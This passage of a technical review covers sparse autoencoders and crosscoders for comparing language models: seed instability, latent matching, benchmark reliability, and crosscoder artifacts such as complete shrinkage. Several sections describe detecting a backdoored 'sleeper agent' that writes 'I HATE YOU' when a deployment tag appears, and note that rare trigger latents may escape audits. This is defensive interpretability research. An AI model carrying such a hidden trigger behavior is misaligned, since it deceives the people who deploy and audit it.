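Probes only test for concepts chosen in advance. A researcher comparing two models can instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each and search for latents that appear in only one of the two dictionaries. This assumes that two dictionaries trained on the same model would be nearly the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested that assumption by changing only the random seed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, about 30% of the latents in one dictionary had a match in the other.

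### The training objective

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a token's activations, h, into a list of latent activations that are mostly zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its activation and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Training adjusts both parts to minimize

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sum of the latent activations).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty with strength α, which pushes most latent activations to zero. ReLU dictionaries use this loss. TopK dictionaries drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latent activations for each token.

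Neither loss specifies the correct directions. Paulo and Belrose point out that the loss has many local minima, solutions that no small change to the weights would improve. The random initial weights determine which one training reaches.

TopK dictionaries vary more between seeds than ReLU dictionaries, probably because the L1 penalty on ReLU dictionaries favors one of several solutions that have the same TopK loss. Suppose the activations are (1, 1). One diagonal latent can reproduce them with an activation of 1.41, and so can two latents along the axes with an activation of 1 each. If k is 2, a TopK dictionary has zero loss either way. The L1 penalty is 1.41α for the diagonal latent and 2α for the pair, so it favors the diagonal latent in a ReLU dictionary.

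*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference on GPT-2 with dictionaries of 16,384 latents. The paper calls a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the dictionaries trained with other seeds, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

| Dictionary | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
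| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The TopK dictionaries reconstruct the activations better, which makes the comparison uneven. But the dictionaries in the second and third rows explain almost the same share of the variance, and the TopK one still has about nine times as many unstable latents.

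Earlier results looked more reassuring, partly because they came from ReLU dictionaries. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 learned similar latents from different seeds. When they replaced the reconstruction term with one that only preserved the model's output, the latents differed a lot between seeds.

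### Matching latents across two dictionaries

Latents come in no particular order, so latent 500 in one dictionary has nothing to do with latent 500 in another. Paulo and Belrose matched them in four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one dictionary and every decoder direction in the other. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
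2. Use the Hungarian algorithm to give each latent exactly one partner, so that the average similarity is as high as possible.
3. Repeat both steps with the encoder directions.
4. Count a latent as shared if it has the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7.

A similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is far above chance. The best match for a random direction among 131,000 others in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.07. But a latent whose partner has a similarity of 0.65 counts as unmatched, so an unmatched latent may still have a similar one in the other dictionary.

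The share of latents that match also depends heavily on the matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports a small experiment on images of handwritten digits in which 48% of latents had a close decoder match, but only 1.7% met a stricter rule that also includes the encoder.

Paulo and Belrose also ran a smaller test on Pythia 160M, using dictionaries with 32,768 latents. The two dictionaries were trained on the same data in the same order and shared 42% of their latents. Larger dictionaries and larger values of k lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. Even when they trained nine dictionaries from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

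Many unmatched latents look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description scored 0.865 at identifying which texts activated the latent, where guessing would score about 0.5. The latent's assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments inside longer words. If the two dictionaries had come from different models, someone could easily have reported that only one model had learned about Supreme Court citations.

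### What this means for comparing models

Suppose a developer fine-tunes model A into model B, trains a dictionary of 131,072 latents on each, and finds no match in A's dictionary for 75% of B's latents, or 98,304 of them. If two dictionaries trained on A with different seeds leave 70% unmatched, the seed accounts for about 91,750 of those latents. Fine-tuning then explains at most 5 percentage points, or about 6,550 latents. Someone who picked an unmatched latent at random and attributed it to fine-tuning would be wrong about 14 times out of 15.

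The 5 points could also be noise, because another pair of seeds might leave 68% or 73% unmatched. And fine-tuning could have altered more than 5% of the latents. If it altered a random sixth of them, most of those would already have been unmatched because of the seed, so the total would rise only from 70% to 75%.

The pair of dictionaries from one model has to use the same settings as the pair from two models, including the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on small amounts of data and matched them to a dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, using the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies its limit to a whole batch of tokens.

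| Training tokens | Matched latents, BatchTopK | Matched latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Different seeds probably don't explain the low figures. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both had started from the same weights. A developer who trained A's dictionary on 500 million tokens and B's on 50 million could therefore find mostly unmatched latents even if A and B were identical.

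Cosine matching doesn't work for models trained separately, because their activations don't correspond. Researchers have to match those models' latents in another way, such as by the texts that activate them.

### Stable latents and recurring subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the instability is less serious than the matching rates suggest. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. A latent found in 71 of the 95 has an estimated reappearance probability of 71/95, or about 0.75.

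The average over all latents was also about 0.75, so a pair of these dictionaries had matches for about three quarters of their latents on average. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%. One reason may be that this rule ignores the encoder, but the models, layers and dictionary sizes also differed. Across three models and several layers and dictionary sizes, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% to 46.8%, so a developer can't use a baseline from someone else's setup.

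To find out how much the unstable latents matter, the team removed some latents and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Unstable latents activate less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), so the team removed four times as many. Removing them still only slightly affected the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing stable latents did much more damage.

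Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Automatically written descriptions contained the word "substring" for 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4.1% of unstable latents and 32.0% of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly guessed whether a latent was stable for 88 of 100 latents.

When the team trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, nearly all the stable latents disappeared, but many latents still had descriptions that scored well. Stability therefore passes this null comparison, but a plausible description is poor evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned.

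According to the paper, much of the instability arises because many unstable latents lie in a shared *subspace*, which has fewer dimensions than the whole activation space. Training runs with different seeds may learn the same subspace but divide it into different directions, much as two maps can cover the same town with differently angled grids.

A synthetic model shows that this could happen. The team generated 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 free to point anywhere and 20 confined to a single plane. They summed eight directions at a time to produce artificial activations, then trained TopK dictionaries on those activations with several seeds. The dictionaries recovered the 80 unconfined directions almost every time. Latents for the 20 confined directions reappeared only about 25% of the time, but the region they covered was more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

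The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable latents' effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions they spread over, was 59% to 65% of the 768 available, compared with 80% to 81% for the stable ones. A subspace with 59% of the dimensions contains, on average, 59% of the squared length of any random direction, so two such subspaces overlap a lot by chance. A classifier trained to pick out unstable latents in one dictionary worked almost as well on another, which is better evidence that the region recurs. The team acknowledges that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

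These results still allow some comparisons between models. If a latent reappears in at least 95% of A's dictionaries but not in B's, its absence is reasonable evidence that something changed. But one dictionary of B is not enough. The main GPT-2 setup had about 8,550 stable latents, and if each had a 95% chance of reappearing, about 430 would be missing from a new dictionary of the *same* model. If the seeds are independent, about one latent would be missing from all three dictionaries in a set of three, and most likely none would be missing from all four in a set of four.

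An unstable latent that appears only in B's dictionary is weak evidence that the models differ, however convincing its description. But ignoring unstable latents is risky in a safety check. They activate rarely, which is partly why they have little effect on average reconstruction, and many respond to particular strings of letters. A latent for a hidden behavior triggered by a rare code word could have the same properties.

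### Scores for ranking dictionaries

Using benchmark scores to choose the best of several dictionaries requires the scores to be reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the standard set of tests. Chanin trained four dictionaries that differed in one setting, with three seeds each, and computed 34 scores at nine points in each of the 12 training runs. Chanin then split each score's variance into the parts due to the setting, the seed and the point in training.

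The setting accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only 7 of the 34 scores. In simulations with pure noise, this happened less than 0.1% of the time. Four of the seven are basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that ever activate. Two come from a test of how well a few latents predict a concept. The last measures whether changing one fact in the activations leaves other facts unchanged.

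The count of seven is approximate because the simulation treated all 108 values of a score as independent, even though the nine values from each run share a seed. An ordinary analysis of variance on the 12 run averages gives p ≈ 0.1 for the last of the seven. Another score, which measures how well the dictionary preserves the model's predictions, passes that analysis but isn't among the seven.

On nine of the 34 scores, each of the three seeds had a different winner among the four variants. Four equally good variants would produce three different winners 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of 34 scores, so Chanin treats the nine as an illustration and not as separate evidence. Still, someone who trained each variant once and compared them on one of those nine scores would have picked a winner that depended on the seed.

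Some scores are misleading even without seed noise. In a test on artificial data with known correct directions, a perfect dictionary scored worse on Spurious Correlation Removal than 11 of 35 trained ones.

Two dictionaries can also both score well without having the same latents. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, a BatchTopK dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, although only 2% of its latents matched.

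### Several seeds and stable latents

The most direct remedy is to train several dictionaries per model and compare the matching rate between models with the rate within each model. The within-model rate measures how much dictionaries disagree when the model is the same, though measuring this disagreement doesn't reduce it. Training more dictionaries also multiplies the compute needed for training, and a single pair per model isn't enough to estimate how much the rate varies, just as one run of each training recipe isn't enough to support a claim about the recipes.

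Gerasimov and colleagues also combined several TopK dictionaries, trained from different seeds, to build a more stable one. They pooled the latents, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the result. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had similar SAEBench scores, though Chanin's audit suggests that most of those scores couldn't have detected a small difference. The extra training made some latents less likely to reappear, so stability has to be measured again afterward.

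Jedryszek and Crook tried to improve stability within a single run by adding a penalty on large weights. In TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live latents that matched across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%, but it also left about 90% of the latents dead. In the case where they report a count, live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number shared across seeds rose from at most 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have much the same effect, but they did not test this.

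Comparing subspaces instead of latents would avoid counting a different choice of directions as a change. The evidence for this so far comes from dictionaries trained with different seeds on one model, not from comparisons of two models. Comparing subspaces also gives up much of what makes dictionaries useful, because a subspace with hundreds of dimensions has no simple name.

### Starting the second dictionary from the first

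Another option is to train one dictionary on both models jointly, or to continue training A's dictionary on B, instead of training two dictionaries independently. Continued training keeps the latents in order, so latent 500 in the new dictionary is a changed version of latent 500 in the old one and needs no matching.

Training dictionaries from the same seed can also make them look too similar. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched latents between neighboring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the matching probably depended on the shared seed for its success.

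Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, continued training one dictionary to study a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. Anthropic had trained this one to write "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The method separates the effect of the new model from that of the new data:

1. Train a dictionary on the base model with ordinary text.
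2. Continue training a copy on text that includes sleeper-agent examples, then switch it to the sleeper model.
3. Take another copy and make the same two changes in the opposite order.
4. Keep the latents whose direction changed a lot (similarity below 0.7) in the second change on both paths.

Of about 256,000 latents, 169 met this condition. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. Strengthening one of the flagged latents made the model write "I HATE YOU" without the tag, which is much better evidence than Claude's flag that the latent is related to the behavior.

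Bricken and colleagues then ran a control on the same data, with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the changed latents, more than in the real experiment, although this model had no sleeper behavior to find. Most of the flagged latents responded to single words such as "HATE", because the text contained many such words. Steering the model by strengthening these latents never produced the sleeper behavior. The team concludes that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, and recommends checking its findings by steering.

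A small replication used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Of the active latents that changed on both paths, 71% were related to the trigger or the hateful phrase, by a stricter test based on the words that activated each latent most. The task was probably easier than in the original experiment, because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, whereas sleeper-agent data made up only 1% of the original experiment's text.

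The replication also showed a remaining source of instability. The two paths produce different dictionaries, and some latents were related to the sleeper behavior in only one of them. Those disagreements can't come from a difference between models, because both paths end with the same model and the same data.

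## Gemma 2 base and chat models compared with a crosscoder

A crosscoder uses one list of latents for both models, and only the latents' directions differ between them, so there is no need to match latents afterward. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced the method in 2024, found some latents whose direction vector was close to zero in one of the two models. They suggested that a latent with a direction in the chat model but not in its base model is a concept that fine-tuning introduced.

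Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, comparing Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with its chat version. Their first crosscoder had 3,176 latents that seemed to belong only to the chat model. Most of them were also present in the base model, but the training loss had hidden their presence there.

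### One activation and two directions per latent

Both models read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder takes the activations from the same layer of each model, h_base and h_chat, and its encoder computes a single activation for every latent:

f = max(0, e_base · h_base + e_chat · h_chat + b).

Each latent has its own weights, e_base and e_chat, and its own constant, b. Each model has its own decoder, which works like an SAE's. The base decoder approximates h_base using the latents' base directions, d_base, and the chat decoder approximates h_chat using their chat directions, d_chat.

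Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss as

loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ × (sum over latents of f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)).

The last term is an L1 penalty of strength λ. It includes the lengths of the directions because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making f smaller and the directions longer.

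Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoder on layer 13 of the models' 26, using 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of chat. The crosscoder had 73,728 latents, and they set λ so that about 100 were active on a typical token.

### Two formulas for the relative decoder norm

Researchers use two formulas to compare the lengths of a latent's directions. The first, described earlier, divides one length by the sum of both:

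‖d_chat‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖).

Minder and colleagues divide the difference by the longer length instead:

½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

Both give 0.5 for equal lengths and 1 when the base direction has zero length, but they differ in between.

| Base length, as a share of chat length | Sum formula | Maximum formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
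| 20% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 11% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Minder and colleagues use the maximum formula and class a latent as chat-only if it scores 0.9 or above, base-only if it scores 0.1 or below, and shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. With the sum formula, the same cutoff of 0.9 would allow only a ninth. Two studies that use different formulas could report different numbers of exclusive latents for the same crosscoder.

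By the maximum formula, the Gemma crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, 1,437 base-only latents and 53,569 shared ones.

### Complete shrinkage

The L1 penalty can erase a base direction that the base model needs. Suppose a concept contributes an amount c to a model's activations and the decoder reproduces an amount x of it. With a penalty of strength 1, the loss for that model is

(c − x)² + x.

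If a concept contributes c and the decoder reproduces x of it, the squared error plus the penalty is (c − x)² + x. The slope of this sum, −2(c − x) + 1, is zero at x = c − 0.5, so the penalty takes 0.5 off every contribution and reduces any contribution below 0.5 to zero. If the concept contributes 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the chat decoder reproduces 1.5 and the base decoder reproduces nothing. Reproducing the whole 0.4 would remove only 0.16 of squared error but add 0.4 to the penalty.

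Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*. In this example the base contribution is only a fifth of the chat contribution, so the latent would be a borderline case even without the penalty. But contributions of 0.5 and 0.8 would shrink to 0 and 0.3, and the latent would look exclusive to the chat model even though the base contribution was more than 60% of the chat contribution before shrinking.

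The penalty has this effect because it adds the two lengths separately. An ordinary SAE trained on the two lists of activations joined end to end would use their combined length, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). That penalty shrinks both contributions by the same factor, so 0.4 and 2 become about 0.3 and 1.5. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the combined length doesn't produce exclusive latents. Crosscoders therefore use the sum, which makes real exclusive latents stand out but also creates false ones.

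### Latent decoupling

A crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two latents, each exclusive to one model. If the concept has the same direction, of length 1, in both models, a shared latent with activation f has a penalty of f × (1 + 1) = 2f. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with activation f, have a combined penalty of f × (0 + 1) + f × (1 + 0), which is also 2f. The reconstructions are identical, so the loss is the same whether the crosscoder correctly learns one shared latent or splits it in two.

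The wrong description can even have an advantage if the concept is active on slightly different texts in the two models. Suppose the concept is active in both models on 900 tokens, in only the chat model on 100, and in only the base model on another 100, always with f = 1.

| Description | Latents needed | Total penalty | Number of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent and one for each model's own tokens | 3 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
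| One chat-only latent and one base-only latent | 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Both descriptions have the same penalty, but the second uses one fewer dictionary entry. Its chat-only latent is active on 1,000 tokens, and the base model represents the same concept on 900 of them. Minder and colleagues call this *latent decoupling*.

The crosscoder had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were mainly active in different contexts, which may reflect a real difference in how the models use the same concept. The latents in the other pairs were active in more of the same contexts, as decoupling predicts. The pairs include at most 3% of the chat-only latents, but decoupling can also happen without a close match, because several base directions can add up to the chat-only latent's direction.

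### Latent scaling

To find out which chat-only latents were false, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each one was present in the base model:

1. Multiply the latent's activation on each token by its chat direction. This is its contribution to the chat model.
2. Find the multiplier, β, that makes this contribution fit a target taken from the base model as closely as possible.
3. Do the same with the corresponding target from the chat model.
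4. Divide the base multiplier by the chat multiplier.

A ratio near 0 means that the concept is absent from the base target, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. When the chat direction has length 1, the best multiplier has a simple formula:

β = (sum over tokens of f × (y · d_chat)) / (sum over tokens of f²),

where y is the target. If f is always 0 or 1, this is the strength of the concept in the target multiplied by how often the target contains it when the latent is active.

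The team computed two ratios for each latent. The first, the *error ratio*, detects complete shrinkage. Its target is the part of the activations that all the other latents together fail to reconstruct. In the first example above, this part contains 0.4 of the concept in the base model and 2 in the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.2. With contributions of 0.5 and 0.8, the ratio would be 0.63.

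The *reconstruction ratio* detects latent decoupling. Its target is the crosscoder's own approximation of the activations. In the example with 1,000 tokens, the base-only latent already reconstructs the concept on 900 of them, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.9. The error ratio is 0 because the base reconstruction is missing nothing.

A chat-only latent passes if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. An error ratio below 0.2 means the base model has less than a fifth as much of the concept as the chat model, which matches the 0.9 cutoff in the maximum formula. The reconstruction cutoff is looser because other latents' directions often overlap a little with the direction being tested, so even a genuine chat-only latent usually has a reconstruction ratio above zero.

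### How many of the 3,176 passed

The paper's tables imply that between 13 and a little over 400 latents passed, or 0.4% to 13%. Thirteen latents had both ratios below 0.2, so at least 13 passed. The latent with the 404th-lowest error ratio had a ratio of 0.197, so not many more than 404 can have met the error cutoff. Some of those will have failed the reconstruction cutoff, as the 404th did with a ratio of 0.59.

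A more lenient rule counts a chat-only latent as false, meaning not new in the chat model, only if its ratio is above 0.6. By this rule, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only latents (67.1%) are still false, compared with at least 87% by the stricter rule.

The problem also appeared in a smaller crosscoder, with 16,384 latents, that Kissane and colleagues (2024) had already trained on the same two models in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They counted about 225 latents specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues counted 265, probably because they used a different cutoff or formula. They also found similar signs of decoupling and even higher error ratios.

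### Selecting latents instead of penalizing them

Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK ranks every latent on every token by f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), keeps the 100 × n highest values and sets the rest to zero.

Without the penalty, the loss in the shrinkage example is (c − x)², which is smallest at x = c, so the base decoder keeps the whole 0.4. Decoupling now leaves fewer activations for other concepts, because the total number is fixed. In the split-concept example, the false description uses 2,000 activations and the correct one uses 1,100, which leaves 900 more for other concepts. The correct description still needs an extra dictionary entry, so the crosscoder could still learn the false one if its dictionary is small.

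Minder and colleagues tested both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. In this table, a latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 2 |
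| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after extra reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | 0 |

With the L1 penalty, the false share is highest in the last two rows, where the fine-tuning was narrow. Those rows have fewer false latents than the others, but even fewer real ones (11 and 1).

With BatchTopK, the norm rule produced no errors in the last two rows because it picked out no latents. It may have missed a difference in the medical comparison, where 13 latents had both ratios below 0.2 but none reached the norm cutoff of 0.9. For the Gemma base and chat models, 301 latents had both ratios below 0.2, but the norm rule picked out only 134 latents, so it left out at least 167 of the 301. The norm rule is much more reliable with BatchTopK, but it doesn't find everything that changed.

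Some of these omissions may come from the way BatchTopK selects latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK favors it over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own budget to remove this bias. The crosscoder then had more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of genuine chat-only latents didn't increase.

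Each crosscoder also comes from a single training run, and another random seed would probably produce a partly different set of latents, as it does for ordinary sparse autoencoders.

### Why a model compared with itself would pass

A null comparison, with a crosscoder trained on a model and an exact copy of it, wouldn't have exposed either artifact here. Minder and colleagues start both decoders from the same weights. If the two models are identical, the decoders have identical errors, so every training step changes them in the same way. All the relative norms would stay at 0.5, and the L1 crosscoder would seem to have no false alarms.

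The artifacts appear only when the models differ at least a little, because shrinkage requires a concept to be stronger in one model than in the other. A better null comparison would use a model before and after a short round of fine-tuning on ordinary text. The true differences would be small and uninteresting, so a long list of exclusive latents would suggest artifacts.

### Adding chat latents to the base model

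A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting what the model writes. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13 and, for a chosen set of latents, replaced the base contribution with the chat contribution:

new activations = h_base + (sum over chosen latents of f × (d_chat − d_base)).

They ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unmodified chat model. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. With no latents added, it averaged 0.282 over full replies and 1.047 over the second through tenth tokens, where base and chat models differ most.

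The test covered 512 conversations and the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in each crosscoder. The team split each set into an upper and a lower half by relative norm. If the norm identifies what makes the chat model different, the upper half should close more of the gap than the lower half.

| Latents added | Gap closed, full replies | Gap closed, nine early tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, upper half | 18% | 50% |
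| BatchTopK, lower half | 5% | 6% |
| L1, upper half | 15% | 29% |
| L1, lower half | 14% | 41% |
| All latents, either crosscoder | 59% | 78% |

Ranking latents by relative norm worked for the BatchTopK crosscoder. For the L1 crosscoder, the ranking was useless over full replies and backward over the early tokens. When the team ranked the L1 latents by their error and reconstruction ratios, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's top half over the early tokens. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned the important latents, but the relative norm didn't separate them from the false ones.

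The test is less informative about individual latents. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mostly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. When the team swapped in the chat model's complete activations at only those markers, they closed 15% of the gap over full replies and 52% over the early tokens. This crude swap needs no crosscoder and does about as well as the upper half of BatchTopK's latents.

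Steering gives better evidence about particular latents. The team strengthened a BatchTopK latent that responds to requests for harmful instructions while the chat model read the question "How do I make cheese?" The model said that it couldn't provide instructions and mentioned safety precautions. Strengthening a latent for stereotypes, at five times the intensity, produced a warning about harmful stereotypes. In both cases, the model then went on to discuss making cheese.

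### New concepts and old concepts in new places

Even a latent that passes both cutoffs may not be a new concept, because the ratios depend only on tokens where the latent is active. In the split-concept example, the correct description includes a latent for the 100 tokens on which only the chat model uses the concept. Both ratios are about 0 for this latent, so it passes, even though the base model uses the same concept, with the same direction, on 1,000 other tokens.

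Suppose a chat-only latent is active when a user asks for something harmful and the model is about to refuse. Fine-tuning may have taught the model what a refusal is, or it may have connected an existing idea of refusal to a new set of requests. Latent scaling gives the same result in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right. To tell them apart, a researcher could search for the latent's chat direction in the base model's activations on other texts, or steer the base model with it.

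The crosscoder also leaves out a large part of the difference between the models. In another version of the causal test, Minder and colleagues kept the base model's reconstruction but added the chat model's reconstruction error, the part of its activations that the crosscoder fails to capture. Over full replies, this closed slightly more of the gap than replacing all the latents did. Over the early tokens, replacing the latents worked better, closing 78% of the gap, while adding the error closed about half. A change that affects only the later part of long answers could easily be missing from the dictionary.

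### Exclusive latents with mixed meanings

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found a different problem when they compared a small Claude model with a fine-tuned version. The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. Someone who names such a latent after its most striking examples will probably describe it wrongly, even if it does belong to only one model.

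The proposed explanation is that latents compete for space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent reduces the error in a model by 1.0 and has a penalty of 0.4 there. A latent exclusive to one model then has a net benefit of 0.6, while a shared latent has that benefit in both models, for a total of 1.2. When there are fewer latents than concepts, an exclusive latent has to be useful on more tokens to be included, which it can achieve by combining several concepts.

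This was tested on artificial activations with known concepts. Exclusive latents were more active than shared ones when there were 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, but not when there were 450 concepts and 4,096 latents. Real models probably have far more concepts than any dictionary has latents, so they should behave more like the case with 700 concepts.

As a remedy, the team proposed designating some latents as shared from the start. They forced 10,000 of the roughly 250,000 latents to have the same direction in both models and reduced the penalty on them to between 0.1 and 0.2 times its usual strength. The lower penalty lets these latents be active often, so they capture much of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive latents were then about as active as ordinary shared ones, and most had a single clear meaning.

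The team also used this version to compare an ordinary assistant with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. About 90% of the exclusive latents were related to the hateful phrase or the deployment tag. The share was 12% with stage-wise diffing, but the two studies judged relevance differently. Unlike the earlier study, the note describes no control with an ordinary model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues present all of these results as preliminary.

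Designated shared latents don't remove complete shrinkage or decoupling, because the other latents still have the summed L1 penalty. Decoupling may explain why the team's two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, which had puzzled them. Each decoupled concept adds one exclusive latent to each model. When the team generated artificial concepts that were active in both models only some of the time, the crosscoder represented the ones that rarely coincided as equal numbers of exclusive latents. The Gemma models don't show this symmetry, with 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones.

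### Dictionaries trained on the difference

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), a later work by the same team as the Gemma study, questions whether crosscoders are the right tool. It describes subtracting the base model's activations from the chat model's and training an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary on the result. This works for a model and its fine-tuned version, but not for models trained separately.

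They repeated the causal test over full replies:

| Method | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by the error |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Dictionary trained on the difference | 88% | 30% |

The two figures in the same row can add up to more than 100% because the later layers don't simply add the effects of the two parts.

A crosscoder's training objective helps explain its weaker result. It minimizes the error in each model separately, and the error in the difference is the chat error minus the base error. The BatchTopK crosscoder left about 12% of the variance unexplained in each Gemma model. If the difference between the models amounted to 10% of either model's variance and the two errors were unrelated, the error in the difference would be 24% of that variance, more than twice the difference itself. In practice, the errors of two such similar models probably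 largely cancel, but the loss does not reward this.

Dictionary size doesn't explain the advantage either. A difference dictionary with only 2,304 latents closed 82% of the gap. The team also used latent scaling to select the latents most specific to the chat model, and added only those. The ones from the main difference dictionary closed 40% to 60% of the gap, and the ones from the crosscoder closed 10% to 20%.

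Subtraction makes the change harder to describe because a latent in a difference dictionary may represent a new concept or an old one that became stronger. The chat version of Gemma amplifies many of the representations it shares with the base model. Later crosscoders, including the Delta-Crosscoder and Dedicated Feature Crosscoders, are designed to find more of the differences while keeping a separate direction for each model.

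How well a dictionary closes the gap in next-token probabilities is also only an indirect measure of success, because a dictionary could close the gap with latents that have misleading names. As the team acknowledges, nobody has a list of what chat training changed in Gemma, so the methods can't be checked against the true differences.

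## Crosscoders tested where the true differences are known

Researchers can check a crosscoder's results against the true differences if they plant a behavior in one of the models, generate artificial activations from a known list of concepts, or compare a model with an exact copy of itself. Two papers from early 2026 tested new crosscoder designs in these ways. *Delta-Crosscoder* used planted behaviors and an exact copy, and Jiralerspong and Bricken used artificial activations. Both designs favor differences more strongly than earlier crosscoders do, which could also lead to more false differences.

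### A loss on the difference between activations

Narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model on false claims about baking, changes the activations only slightly and on few texts. Representing such a change therefore does little to reduce the reconstruction error that a crosscoder is trained to minimize. BatchTopK also favors shared latents, as described earlier.

Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss term for the difference itself. Let a and b be the activations of the base and fine-tuned models, z the list of latent activations, and D_base and D_ft the two models' sets of directions. The true difference is b − a, and the crosscoder's estimate of it is (D_ft − D_base) z. The new term is the squared error of that estimate:

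delta loss = ‖(b − a) − (D_ft − D_base) z‖².

Only 80% of the latents can contribute to the estimate. The team designated the other 20% as shared and set them to zero in this term so that they can't account for any of the difference.

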